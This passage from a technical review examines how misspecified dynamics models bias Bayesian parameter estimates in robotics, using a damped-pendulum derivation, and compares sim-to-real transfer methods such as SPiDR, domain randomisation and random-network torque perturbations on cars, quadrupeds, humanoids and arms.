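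Errors in several parameters can compensate for one another. O'Hagan's second example is an object that warms up in a hot medium and then cools with it. When he fitted a simplified model over the longest of three time ranges, the estimated cooling parameter was nearly right, at 0.401 instead of 0.413. The estimated initial heating rate was 12.77 ± 0.19 instead of 10, the worst estimate of the three ranges. Checking the cooling parameter against an independent measurement would not have revealed the error in the heating rate.

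### Failing to reach even the best value

Convergence to θ* needs its own assumptions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows through examples that it isn't enough for the starting belief to give some probability to the neighbourhood of the best value. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) reports a failure to converge in ordinary regression.

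In their simplest experiment, each data point depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1 and y is noise around zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The learner chooses among polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere. The best available answer, the constant zero, is in the model and has substantial probability in the starting belief. But after 100 points the learner favoured wiggly curves that fitted the noise. As the data grew, it moved to more and more complicated polynomials, which predicted poorly.

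The points at (0, 0) cause the failure, even though they lie exactly on the right curve and so look the easiest to fit. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the learner without them, or made the noise equal across points, standard Bayesian regression worked very well.

Their explanation distinguishes a belief's combined forecast from the individual parameter values behind it. The combined forecast averages many Gaussian predictions, and such an average can have a shape that no single Gaussian has. de Heide, Grünwald and van Ommen, in *Bayesian Inconsistency under Model Misspecification*, attribute this to the model not being convex, meaning that mixtures of its members can fall outside it. A mixture of bad polynomials can therefore assign higher probability to the data than the best single polynomial. Bayes' rule then gives the mixture more weight, even though its average curve is far from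 the right one.

The result requires uneven noise that the model treats as even, many points with almost no noise, and a model with very many parameters. In the longer first version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) compared models with up to 50 and up to 100 input variables. The belief eventually recovered in both cases, but it needed far more data with 100. They infer that it would never recover if the number of variables had no upper limit, but acknowledge that their experiments do not prove this. When they moved the points with almost no noise elsewhere and gave them a little noise, the effect persisted on a smaller scale.

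This failure might affect a residual model with dozens of learned terms, especially on a robot that stands still half the time and so records many nearly identical readings with almost no noise. It does not affect a belief about a single cable length, because that belief has only one parameter.

### A pendulum that seems too long

The omission of damping can be worked out exactly for a pendulum. The pendulum has length L and damping b, starts from rest at a small angle φ₀, and swings freely until it stops. Sensors record its angle φ and its angular acceleration a. Writing v for the angular velocity,

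a = −(g/L)φ − bv + noise

The model has no damping. It predicts a = −kφ, where the only unknown, k, is g divided by the length. With Gaussian noise and a starting belief that is flat in k, the belief centres on the least-squares value, which minimises the sum of (a + kφ)²:

k̂ = −Σaφ / Σφ²

Substituting the real acceleration, and leaving out the noise because it averages to zero, gives

k̂ → g/L + b × Σφv / Σφ²

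The second term is the bias. If the samples are frequent, integrals over time can replace the sums. The product φv is the rate of change of φ²/2, which falls from φ₀²/2 to zero over the whole swing, so the integral of φv is −φ₀²/2.

The integral of φ² takes two steps. Multiplying the equation of motion by v and integrating gives ∫v² dt = gφ₀²/(2bL), which expresses the fact that damping uses up all of the initial energy. Multiplying it by φ instead, integrating, and inserting this result gives

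∫φ² dt = φ₀²/(2b) × (1 + b²L/g)

Therefore

k̂ → g/L − b²/(1 + b²L/g) = (g/L)/(1 + b²L/g)

and the estimated length g/k̂ tends to

L(1 + b²L/g)

Damping opposes gravity while the pendulum moves towards the vertical, so the pull looks too weak, and adds to gravity while the pendulum moves away, so the pull looks too strong. As the swing decays, each inward movement starts from a larger angle than the next outward movement reaches, so the weak readings carry more weight. In the model, a weaker pull implies a longer pendulum, so the length estimate is biased upwards.

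For L = 0.52 m and b = 2 per second, b²L/g is 0.212 and the estimate tends to 0.63 m, which is 11 cm too long. The standard deviation of k̂ is the acceleration noise divided by the square root of Σφ². With φ₀ = 0.5 rad, 30 samples a second and noise of 0.2 rad/s², Σφ² is about 2.27, so k̂ has a standard deviation of 0.13 per second squared, equivalent to about 0.005 m in length. The error in the estimated length is therefore about 20 standard deviations after one swing, which practically dies out within three seconds. After 100 releases of the pendulum, the standard deviation falls to about 0.0005 m and the error is about 200 standard deviations.

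The derivation replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, which is 4% too large at 0.5 rad. It assumes that the pivot stays still, damping is exactly proportional to speed, the sensors measure the angle without error, and the noise in the acceleration is independent from one sample to the next. It also replaces sums with integrals, which changes the result slightly. With 30 samples per second and the first taken at the moment of release, the exact sums give 0.62 m.

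The damping in the example is strong, since the swing loses 63% of its amplitude every second. The bias grows with the square of b, so it is small when damping is weak. With b = 0.1 per second, the estimate is only 0.3 mm too long, about a third of its standard deviation after one release. The bias also depends on the fitting method. An engineer who timed the damped swing and converted its period into a length would get 0.55 m from the same pendulum.

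### When the error is dangerous

The sign of the error depends on the motion. For any stretch of swinging, the formula before the last substitutions becomes

k̂ → g/L + b × (φ²_end − φ²_start) / (2∫φ² dt)

As the swing decays, the second term is negative and the pendulum seems too long. If a motor with a known torque instead makes the amplitude grow as e^(0.5t), the term is positive and the estimate for the same pendulum tends to about 0.47 m, which is 5 cm too short. If the motor keeps the amplitude constant, the term vanishes over whole cycles and the estimate is right, although the model still has no damping. So a model that gives an accurate estimate from one manoeuvre may not give an accurate one from another.

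Whether it is more dangerous to overestimate or underestimate the cable length depends on the task. Suppose a drone carries a load on the 0.52 m cable and has to clear a wall with a margin of 3 cm. If it estimates the length at 0.63 m, it flies 0.66 m above the wall and the load clears it by 14 cm. If it estimates 0.47 m, it flies 0.50 m above the wall and the load hits the wall 2 cm below the top. Vahs and colleagues measured an overestimate of this kind on a real drone, and it made the drone more cautious.

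The same overestimate is harmful if the drone has to set the load down. A controller that releases the load when the drone's altitude equals the estimated cable length will let go at 0.63 m, when the load is still 11 cm above the ground. Whether a bias is conservative therefore depends on the safety limit and the manoeuvre.

A chance constraint doesn't remove the problem, because the controller computes the probability from its belief. The controller of Vahs and colleagues draws parameter values from the belief and simulates its planned actions with each one. For a 90% requirement, nine draws are enough if all nine simulated trajectories are safe. Their proof requires the draws to come from the true distribution of the parameters. They explain that this may fail because the controller represents its belief by a limited number of sample values. It may also fail because the model omits a force,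 and more sample values don't help with that. In the pendulum example, nine draws would nearly always lie between 0.61 and 0.65 m, so all nine simulations would share almost the same error.

### Remedies and their price

The most direct remedy is to add the missing parameter. If the model includes damping and the belief covers both L and b, the same three-second swing gives the right length with a standard deviation of about 0.004 m, and the damping to within about 0.04 per second. Adding the second unknown reduces precision very little here because the pendulum is fastest when its angle is near zero, which makes the two effects easy to distinguish in the data. However, the engineer has to know which force is missing, and the robot has to move enough to reveal it, since a motionless load gives no information about damping.

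An engineer who doesn't know the form of the force can instead add a flexible error term, such as a Gaussian process, which can take almost any smooth shape. The drawback, in O'Hagan's machine example, is that any value of the efficiency β fits the data perfectly with some error function, so the data alone cannot show how much of the output comes from β and how much from the error term. Adding the error term made the belief about β much wider and stopped it from worsening with more data, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, were good and improved with more data. More data did not improve predictions at an effort of 6, beyond the data's upper limit of 4.

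The estimate improved when O'Hagan built in the knowledge that losses are zero at zero effort and grow with effort. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) likewise report that they recovered the true parameter values only with realistic assumptions about the error term. A robot usually learns a physical parameter in order to extrapolate, since its controller will use the parameter at speeds and loads that the data do not yet cover.

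Another approach is to assume more noise than the sensors have, which keeps the belief wide. Vahs and colleagues suggest tuning the noise level to account for model mismatch. In the pendulum example, the assumed noise would have to rise from 0.2 to about 2 rad/s² before the true length came within two standard deviations of the estimate. On a robot whose model is right, this setting makes the belief about ten times as wide as it needs to be, so the controller stays cautious for longer. It also only postpones the problem, because after four releases the standard deviation has halved and the true length is again about four standard deviations away. Heavy-tailed noise is a common remedy for occasional wild readings, but it suits damping poorly because damping shifts every reading taken while the pendulum moves.

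Tempering weakens the data directly, by raising the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ)^w × p(θ)

The tempered update is Bayes' rule when w = 1 and leaves the belief unchanged when w = 0. If the model has Gaussian noise of known size, tempering has the same effect as dividing the noise variance by w, so w = 0.01 multiplies the noise standard deviation by ten. The formulas of Grünwald and van Ommen show that tempering and dividing the variance have different effects when the controller also learns the noise level.

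SafeBayes, their method for choosing w, tries a list of values. For each value, it goes through the data in order and scores how well single parameter values drawn from the tempered belief predict the next observation, on average. It keeps the w with the best total score. This scoring penalises a belief whose combined forecast is good but whose individual parameter values predict badly. In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes chose a w of about 0.4, and its predictions were close to the best possible. In other tests with a correct model, it did only slightly worse than standard Bayes.

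But SafeBayes chooses a very small w only when the belief fails to concentrate, and the pendulum's belief concentrates quickly on 0.63 m. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews other ways of setting w. Several aim to make the belief's width match how much the estimate would vary over repeated samples. The estimate varies around θ*, so even a perfectly calibrated w would leave the pendulum's belief centred on the wrong length. Jewson also notes that one number generally can't correct the uncertainty of every parameter. A robot with an unknown mass, length and friction might need a different correction for each.

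Set-membership estimation uses error limits instead of probabilities. The engineer sets a limit on the error of each prediction, and the controller keeps only the parameter values that stay within it for every measurement so far. Suppose the limit is 0.6 rad/s², three times the noise in the example. When the pendulum passes through the vertical, the model predicts zero acceleration for every length, but the real pendulum is moving at 1.4 rad/s and damping slows it at 2.8 rad/s². The error exceeds the limit, so every length is ruled out within half a second of release, which shows that the model or the error limit is wrong. Bayes' rule gives no such signal, because its probabilities always sum to one.

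The drawback is that the result depends on the chosen limit. If the engineer raises it to 3.8 rad/s², enough for the strongest damping force plus the noise, the true length of 0.52 m is certain to survive, but so is every other length from about 0.45 to 0.87 m (calculated here for noise-free readings). A limit of 3.0 rad/s² is worse, because the surviving lengths run from about 0.55 to 0.76 m and exclude the true one. So although an empty set shows that something is wrong, the engineer can't conclude from a non-empty set that the model is right. Gardner, Rogers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning model discrepancy*, use Bayesian history matching for simulators with missing physics. This method also discards implausible parameter values, but it scores them statistically instead of using a hard limit.

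Predictive checks keep the ordinary belief but test its forecasts, by simulating data from the belief and comparing their errors with those of the real data. In the example, the best-fitting undamped pendulum mispredicts the acceleration by about 1.2 rad/s² (root mean square) over the first three seconds, nearly six times the assumed noise of 0.2. The check fails clearly, even though the belief about length is precise to half a centimetre. The errors also mostly oppose the motion, which strongly suggests that the missing force is damping. Raising the assumed noise to 1.2 would make the errors look normal in size, but the true length would still be about 3.5 standard deviations from the estimate, so adding just enough noise to pass the check hides the bias.

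A check can only find model errors that show up in motions the robot has made. If the engineer releases the same pendulum from 0.02 rad, damping never contributes more than 0.13 rad/s², which is too small to distinguish from the noise, so a single swing will usually pass. The belief about length is then wide, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 m, and includes the true length. But a drone that passed this check while hovering gently would have no evidence about fast flight, where a force that grows with speed matters most. A controller that runs the check during operation also needs a response prepared in advance for when the check fails, such as widening the belief or handing over to a backup controller whose safety does not depend on the estimate.

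## Simulation experiments with altered or missing dynamics

To test how well a policy works under different physics, researchers can train it in one simulator and then run it, without further training, in another that differs in a known way. The second simulator takes the place of the real robot. Because the researchers introduced the difference themselves, they can usually trace a failure to its cause, which is harder on a real robot because nobody knows every way it differs from the simulator. They can also repeat a test thousands of times. As and colleagues tested SPiDR both this way and on hardware.

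The second simulator may use parameter values inside or outside the training range, or include a force that the first simulator lacks. Some researchers measure safety cost in these tests, but many record only return or speed.

### Changing the numbers

In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained policies for a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for hopping forward. Policies trained on a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9) became unstable at even slightly different masses, and the robot fell over. They then trained one policy on masses drawn from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, and the robot hopped well at every mass they tested.

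Unlike ordinary domain randomisation, their method learns only from the worst runs. With the setting they used, out of 100 simulated robots with random parameters, it would update the policy from the ten runs with the lowest returns. This improves the policy where it is weakest. But these runs come from the same simulators, so they don't include any forces that the simulators leave out.

In further tests, Rajeswaran and colleagues varied torso mass, ground friction, damping in the foot joint and joint inertia. They report that their policies are also robust to "unmodeled effects", meaning a physical parameter that is fixed throughout training but has a different value in the test. The training simulator still includes that parameter, so this is parametric mismatch, and the result is evidence of robustness to incorrect parameter values rather than to missing forces. They measured the average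 and 10th percentile of the return but no safety cost, so the result concerns performance only.

They also proposed using data from the target robot to correct the range of simulators. The method runs the policy on the target, draws candidate parameter values and weights them by Bayes' rule. It then fits a new distribution to the weighted values, retrains the policy on simulators drawn from that distribution, and repeats.

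This update can fail to reveal a missing force. Suppose the program draws torso masses of 5, 6 and 7 with equal probability. If the recorded motion is twice as likely with a mass of 6 as with 5, and seven times as likely with 7 as with 5, the weights are 10%, 20% and 70%. If an unmodelled force made the motion a million times less likely under all three masses, the weights would be the same, and the program would still retrain the policy around a mass of about 6.6.

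### Measuring cost as well as reward

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, tested both reward and safety. In their main task, PointGoal2 from the Safety Gym benchmark, a simulated robot drives to a goal and incurs a cost when it hits obstacles or enters hazard zones. The cost budget is 10. They trained policies in 2,048 randomised environments and tested them in 64 new ones drawn from three levels of shift:

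| Parameter | Training | Mild | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damping, sideways and forward (×) | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| Damping, turning (×) | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| Motor gear, driving (+) | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| Motor gear, turning (+) | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.3 |
| Mass (×) | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.0 | 0.5 to 2.0 | 0.4 to 2.0 |

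At the mild level, all damping values lie inside the training range, but masses go up to 2.0, above the training maximum of 1.5. If the masses are spread evenly, about 42% of the mild robots are heavier than any robot in training, compared with 33% of the medium ones. The high level extends past the training range at both ends for every parameter. All of these shifts are parametric, because every simulator includes damping.

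Their policy keeps a belief about which environment it is in, in the form of a probability distribution over a short list of numbers called a latent context. Unlike mass or damping, these numbers have no fixed physical meaning. A neural network takes each recorded step (the state, action, next state, reward and cost) and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the numbers. The program multiplies the Gaussians from all the steps to get the belief. During training, it adjusts the network so that the latent context helps predict future reward and cost.

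A product of Gaussians gets narrower with every Gaussian added, even if their means are far apart. If one step gives a mean of 0 and another a mean of 4, both with variance 1, their product has mean 2 and variance 0.5. The belief would therefore narrow even on a robot unlike any in training, just as an ordinary Bayesian belief does when its model is wrong.

Han and Feng make the policy more cautious at first, when the latent estimate may be poor. A second network predicts a distribution of future costs, and the controller averages only the part above a chosen quantile η, which is the worst fifth of outcomes when η = 0.8. The controller adjusts the planned action until this average is within the budget or it reaches a fixed number of adjustments. As the robot collects data, η falls to about 0.25. The schedule for lowering η comes from simulations that measure how quickly the latent estimate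 settles, so the controller becomes less cautious after a given amount of data even if the robot behaves differently from those simulations.

The results for PointGoal2 show why reward alone is a poor test of transfer:

| Method | Reward in training | Reward in test | Cost in training | Cost in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng | 35.2 | 49.6 | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| SPiDR | 35.5 | 43.4 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
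| Domain randomisation | 61.2 | 83.2 | 9.6 | 35.9 |
| No randomisation | 93.0 | 91.4 | 9.7 | 29.6 |
| Training with adversarial sensor errors | 30.2 | 12.9 | 9.8 | 24.1 |

All five methods met the budget in training, but only one did in the test. Domain randomisation earned more reward in the test than in training, but its cost rose to more than three times the budget, higher than that of the policy trained without randomisation. SPiDR came close to the budget, although Han and Feng trained it on much wider parameter ranges than As and colleagues had used. Han and Feng warn that SPiDR's penalty can make it overly cautious under such ranges, and in some runs its robot stopped.

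Most of the improvement over domain randomisation seems to come from the belief. Without the extra early caution, the average test cost was 10.1, already close to the budget. Adding the caution lowered it to 8.9, but the spreads of the two results across runs overlap.

Han and Feng prove a safety guarantee that assumes the real environment falls within the training distribution. Many of the test robots violate this assumption, so their low costs are experimental evidence that the method can work where the guarantee does not apply. In a second simulated task, a car follows other traffic and incurs cost when it closes in on the car ahead too fast or the car behind closes in on it. The cars had 50% to 100% of the default braking force in training but only 20% to 50% in the test. The cost budget was 20, and the average cost was 16.8 for Han and Feng's method, 18.5 for SPiDR, 21.6 for domain randomisation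 and 31.0 without randomisation.

Chen and colleagues found a larger gap between performance and safety for a simulated arm that opens a drawer. Policies trained with domain randomisation and with SPiDR both opened it in 99.6% of episodes, but 84% of SPiDR's episodes stayed within the budget for straining joints against their limits, compared with 0% for domain randomisation. Training covered 0.5 to 1.5 times the drawer's normal damping, and the tests included 0.25 and 2 times. However, the domain randomisation policy was trained without a constraint on joint strain, so it might have exceeded the budget without any shift in dynamics.

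### Adding a force that training lacked

A changed parameter has the same effect as an extra force. Suppose a simulated pendulum is 1.0 m long and the real one is 1.1 m. With the motor off, adding an angular acceleration of 0.89 × sin(angle) rad/s² makes the simulated pendulum move exactly like the real one. Other lengths require other multiples of sin(angle). Damping adds −b × speed, which is not a multiple of sin(angle), so changing the length cannot reproduce it.

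Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, make this argument for a whole humanoid robot. With q for the joint angles, they write its motion as

M(q) × acceleration + C(q, speed) + G(q) + contact torque = motor torque + τ(state)

M, C and G describe inertia, velocity-dependent forces and gravity in the unaltered simulator. The extra torque τ accounts for every parameter changed in training. Domain randomisation can only produce functions τ that the simulator's equations allow, so if the real discrepancy is a different function, the training range never includes it.

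Their method generates τ with a neural network instead. The program draws new random weights for the network at the start of each simulated episode and keeps them fixed throughout. The network takes in the robot's state, including its joint angles and speeds, and outputs an extra torque of up to 50 Nm for each joint and a force of up to 80 N on the robot's base. In one episode the torque may resist the bending of a knee, like a spring, and in another it may resist the knee's speed, like damping. The policy has to keep the robot walking under thousands of such functions, in the hope that the real discrepancy resembles some of them. The networks are not trained, so the method needs no data from the robot.

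Random force injection, an earlier method, adds random offsets and noise to the motor torques. These additions don't depend on the robot's posture, so they poorly approximate a spring that pulls harder as a joint bends.

Cha and colleagues compared the methods by training policies in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and testing them in another, MuJoCo. To add a missing term, they attached a spring to each joint that pulled it back towards its starting angle with 250 Nm per radian. They commanded a forward speed of 0.8 m/s and measured these average speeds:

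| Test condition | Domain randomisation | Random force injection | Random neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal joints | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Joint damping and friction at the top of their ranges | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Added springs | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

With the springs, two of the three domain randomisation policies collapsed and the third made no progress. Policies trained with random networks still walked, but 54.9% slower than commanded. The springs were a severe test because they already apply 50 Nm, the largest torque the networks could add in training, to a joint only 0.2 radians (11 degrees) from its starting angle.

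The comparison favours the new method in two ways. Domain randomisation produced only about half the commanded speed even with normal joints, so the springs account for only part of the gap. The springs' torque also depends only on the joint angle, which is one of the network's inputs. A flexible gearbox would be harder to imitate because it lets the motor and the limb move to different angles, which a function of the limb's current state cannot fully capture. The same applies to gear hysteresis, where the torque depends on how the joint reached its present position.

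In another test, the robot walked with altered feet on soft, rough ground for up to 60 seconds. Training had included none of these conditions. All three policies trained with domain randomisation fell within six seconds. Two of the three trained with random force injection fell, at 12 and 52 seconds. None of the policies trained with random networks fell, though they averaged only 0.47 m/s.

Random networks also helped with ordinary parameter errors. In 2,048 simulated trials with the parameter ranges used for domain randomisation, the success rate was 99.7% with random networks, 94.1% with domain randomisation and 82.3% with random force injection. When Cha and colleagues widened the ranges by 10%, the rates fell to 98.4%, 89.5% and 77.9%. Yet delay was the only one of these parameters that varied during training with random networks.

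They then ran the policies on TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg. On an uneven and slippery laboratory floor, policies from all three methods walked without further training and followed commands about equally well, though those trained with domain randomisation turned most accurately. The methods differed clearly only when the researchers fitted different feet that added 3 kg each, mounted extra batteries on the body and had the robot walk across a gym mat 6 cm thick. All the domain randomisation policies fell. Some policies trained with random force injection crossed the mat, while others fell or veered badly. All three policies trained with random networks crossed it.

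This agrees with the simulations, but the trial was small. The mat was 2 m long, so at the commanded 0.4 m/s the robot needed only about five seconds to cross it. The mass, the feet and the ground also changed together, so the trial can't show which caused the falls. In both the simulations and the hardware trial, the researchers measured speed and falls rather than a safety cost, so a policy that stayed upright while overloading its joints would have counted as a success.

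### Many algorithms under the same shifts

Researchers usually test a new method on shifts they chose themselves, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. Chen and colleagues tested 20 algorithms, 14 of them designed for robustness, under the same 220 altered conditions. They scored return on a scale where 0 is typically the return of a random policy and 100 that of a strong reference policy. The robust algorithms scored higher on average than the others at every level of shift. Both groups' scores fell from the smallest shifts to the largest, and the robust algorithms' lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1.

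Most of these shifts are parametric. In the walking tasks, for example, the researchers scaled gravity, body shape and motor gearing by 10% to 40%. A few conditions add dry friction in a maze or wind around a landing craft, and these appear to be missing terms. The average lead combines both kinds of shift, so it cannot show how well the algorithms handle missing forces alone. It also does not measure safety, because the scores include no cost.

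A separate test of delays is more informative about missing effects. Chen and colleagues delayed each of a hopping robot's actions by one or two control steps, or 8 to 16 milliseconds. They tested the strongest algorithm that learns by interacting with a simulator and the strongest that learns from recorded data. The delay reduced the score by about two-thirds, because a robot that reacts late while balancing falls over. When they combined the delay with random pushes, noisy torques, and changes in mass, friction and motor strength, both algorithms scored less than half as much as under normal conditions.

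An algorithm's intended purpose did not reliably predict where it did best. An algorithm that trains against misleading sensor readings coped best with altered actions, while domain randomisation, designed for altered dynamics, also coped best with delayed actions. In a test with a simulated humanoid, the two policies with the highest task scores stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes with delayed actions.

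### Omissions that nobody tests

In all the simulated tests, the researchers had to think of an effect before they could add it. Moving a policy to a different simulator, as Cha and colleagues did, also introduces unplanned differences, but only where the two simulators differ. If both model the robot's links as rigid, the test can't show what happens when a link bends. With random networks, engineers can train a policy without specifying the form of a missing force, but they still choose the maximum torque and the inputs that the torque can depend on. Researchers also have to choose the forces they use to test whether the training worked.

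The change in dynamics also has to be large enough to expose the failure. In the earlier example of the coasting cart, the simulator includes damping of 0.5 per second that the real cart lacks. An engineer who tested the policy with 10% less damping would see the cart stop after 6.67 m, just short of the wall at 7 m. The simulated cart reaches the wall only if the engineer lowers the damping by more than about 14%.

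## Hardware experiments with fixed policies

A real robot is subject to every force its simulator leaves out, including those that nobody thought to add to a simulated test. But researchers usually make only a few runs on hardware, and a few safe runs are weak evidence that a policy is safe.

### A race car and a quadruped

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. SPiDR raises the safety cost used in training wherever randomised simulators' predictions differ. The team compared it with domain randomisation under the same cost budget. They trained every policy entirely in simulation, then ran it five times on the car or ten times on the quadruped.

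The car has to reach a goal in a rectangular arena with three obstacles. Each step inside an obstacle's radius adds a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so a fast crash counts for more than a gentle touch. Each step outside the arena adds a cost of 1. The quadruped follows commands to walk at up to 0.45 m/s and turn at up to 1.3 rad/s, and every policy received the same sequence of commands. The quadruped incurs a cost when a joint comes near the end of its range, because large joint movements can make the legs hit each other, which can damage the robot or make it fall.

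Domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots. SPiDR stayed within the budget in simulation and on hardware. The SPiDR paper plots these costs but does not give the values. The extra caution did not make SPiDR worse at either task. On the car it earned more reward, because policies trained with domain randomisation drove fast and often overshot the goal. On the quadruped, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and hardware.

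As and colleagues then repeated the quadruped experiment with a different learning algorithm, PPO. SPiDR again met the budget on the robot, while domain randomisation again met it only in simulation, so the result does not depend on one algorithm.

As and colleagues also ran RAMU, an earlier robust method that uses pessimistic estimates of future reward and cost. It followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR never fell. However, they trained RAMU in a single simulator without randomisation, as its original software does, and they believe this is the main reason it failed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether RAMU's form of pessimism is worse than SPiDR's. They suggest combining RAMU with domain randomisation but did not test this.

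### Choosing the penalty on the real robot

To choose λ, which sets the size of SPiDR's penalty, As and colleagues tried values of 65, 60, 55, 45 and 0 on the real car. Setting λ to 0 gives plain domain randomisation. With λ = 45, the car met the budget and still reached the goal.

Only the first value in such a search is zero-shot, since hardware results guide the choice of every later one. According to As and colleagues, the first run is already safe if the engineer starts with a large enough λ, and later runs only improve performance. But the λ required depends on how inaccurate the simulator is, which the engineer has to judge beforehand.

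The search can also make the final policy look safer than it is. If an engineer lowers λ until the measured cost is just within the budget, a policy whose true average cost is slightly too high may pass by luck, especially with only five runs. New runs with λ fixed would remove this bias.

A simpler alternative is to train with a smaller budget and no penalty. As and colleagues tried this on the real car with training budgets of 7.5 and 0. The cost fell but still exceeded the limit. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm did not find a policy that met the constraint, so that failure was partly due to optimisation. As and colleagues also object that a smaller budget demands the same extra caution in every state, even where the simulators are accurate.

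### What the car's simulator leaves out

Among SPiDR's tests, the race car has the clearest structural mismatch between simulator and hardware. Its training simulator uses a "bicycle" model, with one front and one rear wheel, that ignores the forces between the tyres and the ground, so the simulated car goes where its wheels point at any speed.

Suppose a model car is 0.3 m from axle to axle and turns its front wheels by 20 degrees. Without tyre slip, it drives in a circle of radius 0.82 m. At 1.5 m/s this requires a sideways acceleration of 2.7 m/s², which most tyres can provide. At 3 m/s it requires 10.9 m/s². If the tyres can provide only 8 m/s², the tightest possible circle has a radius of 1.13 m, so the car runs about 30 cm wide and may hit an obstacle that a car simulated without tyre slip would miss.

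As and colleagues tested this mismatch in simulation by moving the policies to a model with tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. SPiDR met the budget, but domain randomisation, RAMU and training in a single simulator did not.

The penalty based on disagreement protected the car from tyre slip even though none of the training simulators contained it, probably because training varied the throttle response, so the simulators disagreed more when the car drove hard. The penalty then favoured slower driving, which needs less grip. As and colleagues observed slower driving but did not test whether this prevented the violations. In the earlier example of a cart that coasts into a wall, the missing force mattered most where the simulators agreed, so the penalty gave no such protection.

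The other five simulated tasks mostly test incorrect parameter values. As and colleagues fixed a parameter such as pole length, torso length or floor friction during training and changed it in the test. In one task, they trained a robot at its normal damping and tested it at as little as 60% of that value. SPiDR met the budget in all five tasks, while domain randomisation and training in a single simulator exceeded it in all five. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks shared with an established benchmark, and did clearly worse only on the car.

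As and colleagues also found that the average penalty was larger than the difference in cost between training and test in all six tasks, though only just for a walking humanoid. In the three walking and running tasks where they varied the number of extra simulators, eight were enough to keep the cost within the budget, and up to 32 added little training time.

### How controller gains hide and amplify errors

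A policy for an arm or a legged robot often sends target joint angles to a faster controller, which sets the motor torques. A common form of this controller is

torque = K_p × (target angle − angle) − K_d × speed

The gain K_p acts like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards its target. K_d acts like damping, except that the motor produces it. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) studied how these gains affect transfer to a Franka Research 3, a seven-joint arm.

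The researchers tested 49 combinations of gains and fitted a separate simulator to each. The real arm moved its joints in a smooth wave of 0.1 radians for four seconds, and an optimiser adjusted the simulated stiffness, damping, friction and motor inertia until the simulated motion matched. They then trained target-reaching policies in the fitted simulators and ran them on the arm without further training. For each combination, they made 30 real runs and measured the trajectory error, which is the sum of the mean squared differences in joint position and speed between matching simulated and real runs.

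The best-fitting simulators belonged to controllers that were both stiff and heavily damped. Their fitting error was less than a tenth of the error for other gains. Yet policies using these controllers transferred worst:

| Task | Stiff and heavily damped | All other gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reach joint angles, no randomisation | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| Reach joint angles, 10% randomisation | 0.060 | 0.018 |
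| Reach a hand position, no randomisation | 0.198 | 0.123 |

The good fit is misleading because a stiff controller hides the effect of forces that the simulator lacks. If a joint has 2 Nm of friction that the simulator omits, then with K_p = 400 Nm per radian the joint can stop 0.005 radians short of its target, which is hardly noticeable. With K_p = 20, it can stop 0.1 radians short, and the fitting error is obvious.

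Once a policy sets the targets, the same stiffness can amplify errors. If a small difference between the real and simulated arm makes the policy misplace a target by 0.02 radians, the stiff controller adds 8 Nm of torque, while the soft one adds 0.4 Nm. The larger torque moves the arm further from the states covered in training, so the policy's next target may be worse. High damping similarly turns a small speed error into a large torque.

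Bronars and colleagues offer this amplification as a hypothesis, and several of their observations support it. The usual failure was a rapid oscillation that appeared only when the policy issued the commands. The controller was stable when it followed smooth commands. With stiff, heavily damped gains, the policy also received observations on the real arm that were very unlikely in simulation. Trajectory error was largest where the policy's outputs differed most between simulation and hardware.

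Their appendix includes a formula for a simpler case, in which random errors of variance σ² disturb the target of a single joint:

variance of position = σ² × K_p / (2K_d)

According to this formula, more damping should reduce the error, but on the real arm, trajectory error grew with both stiffness and damping. The two results do not conflict, because the formula assumes that each error is independent of the last and so leaves out the feedback in which one wrong movement leads the policy to choose another.

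Randomising the fitted parameters by 10% during training did not stop the oscillation, and average errors were higher than without randomisation. One possible reason is that the varied parameters did not include the missing effects. For instance, the real controller updated its torques 1,000 times a second, while the simulator computed the physics only 100 times a second to save training time. Bronars and colleagues also mention flexible joints and gear dynamics.

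Retraining the policies to send commands at 10 Hz instead of 100 Hz helped more, reducing the share of runs that ended in oscillation from 21.8% to 5.0%. At the lower rate, the joints have time to settle before the next command. But an arm moving at 1 m/s then travels 10 cm between commands instead of 1 cm, which matters if it has to avoid a person or an obstacle.

When choosing training settings, Bronars and colleagues preferred policies that respected the robot's limits on position, speed and torque in simulation, but they did not measure safety on the real arm. They measured trajectory error, which is how far the real motion departs from the simulated one, and an arm could match its simulation perfectly and still hit something.

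### A drone that flies close to obstacles

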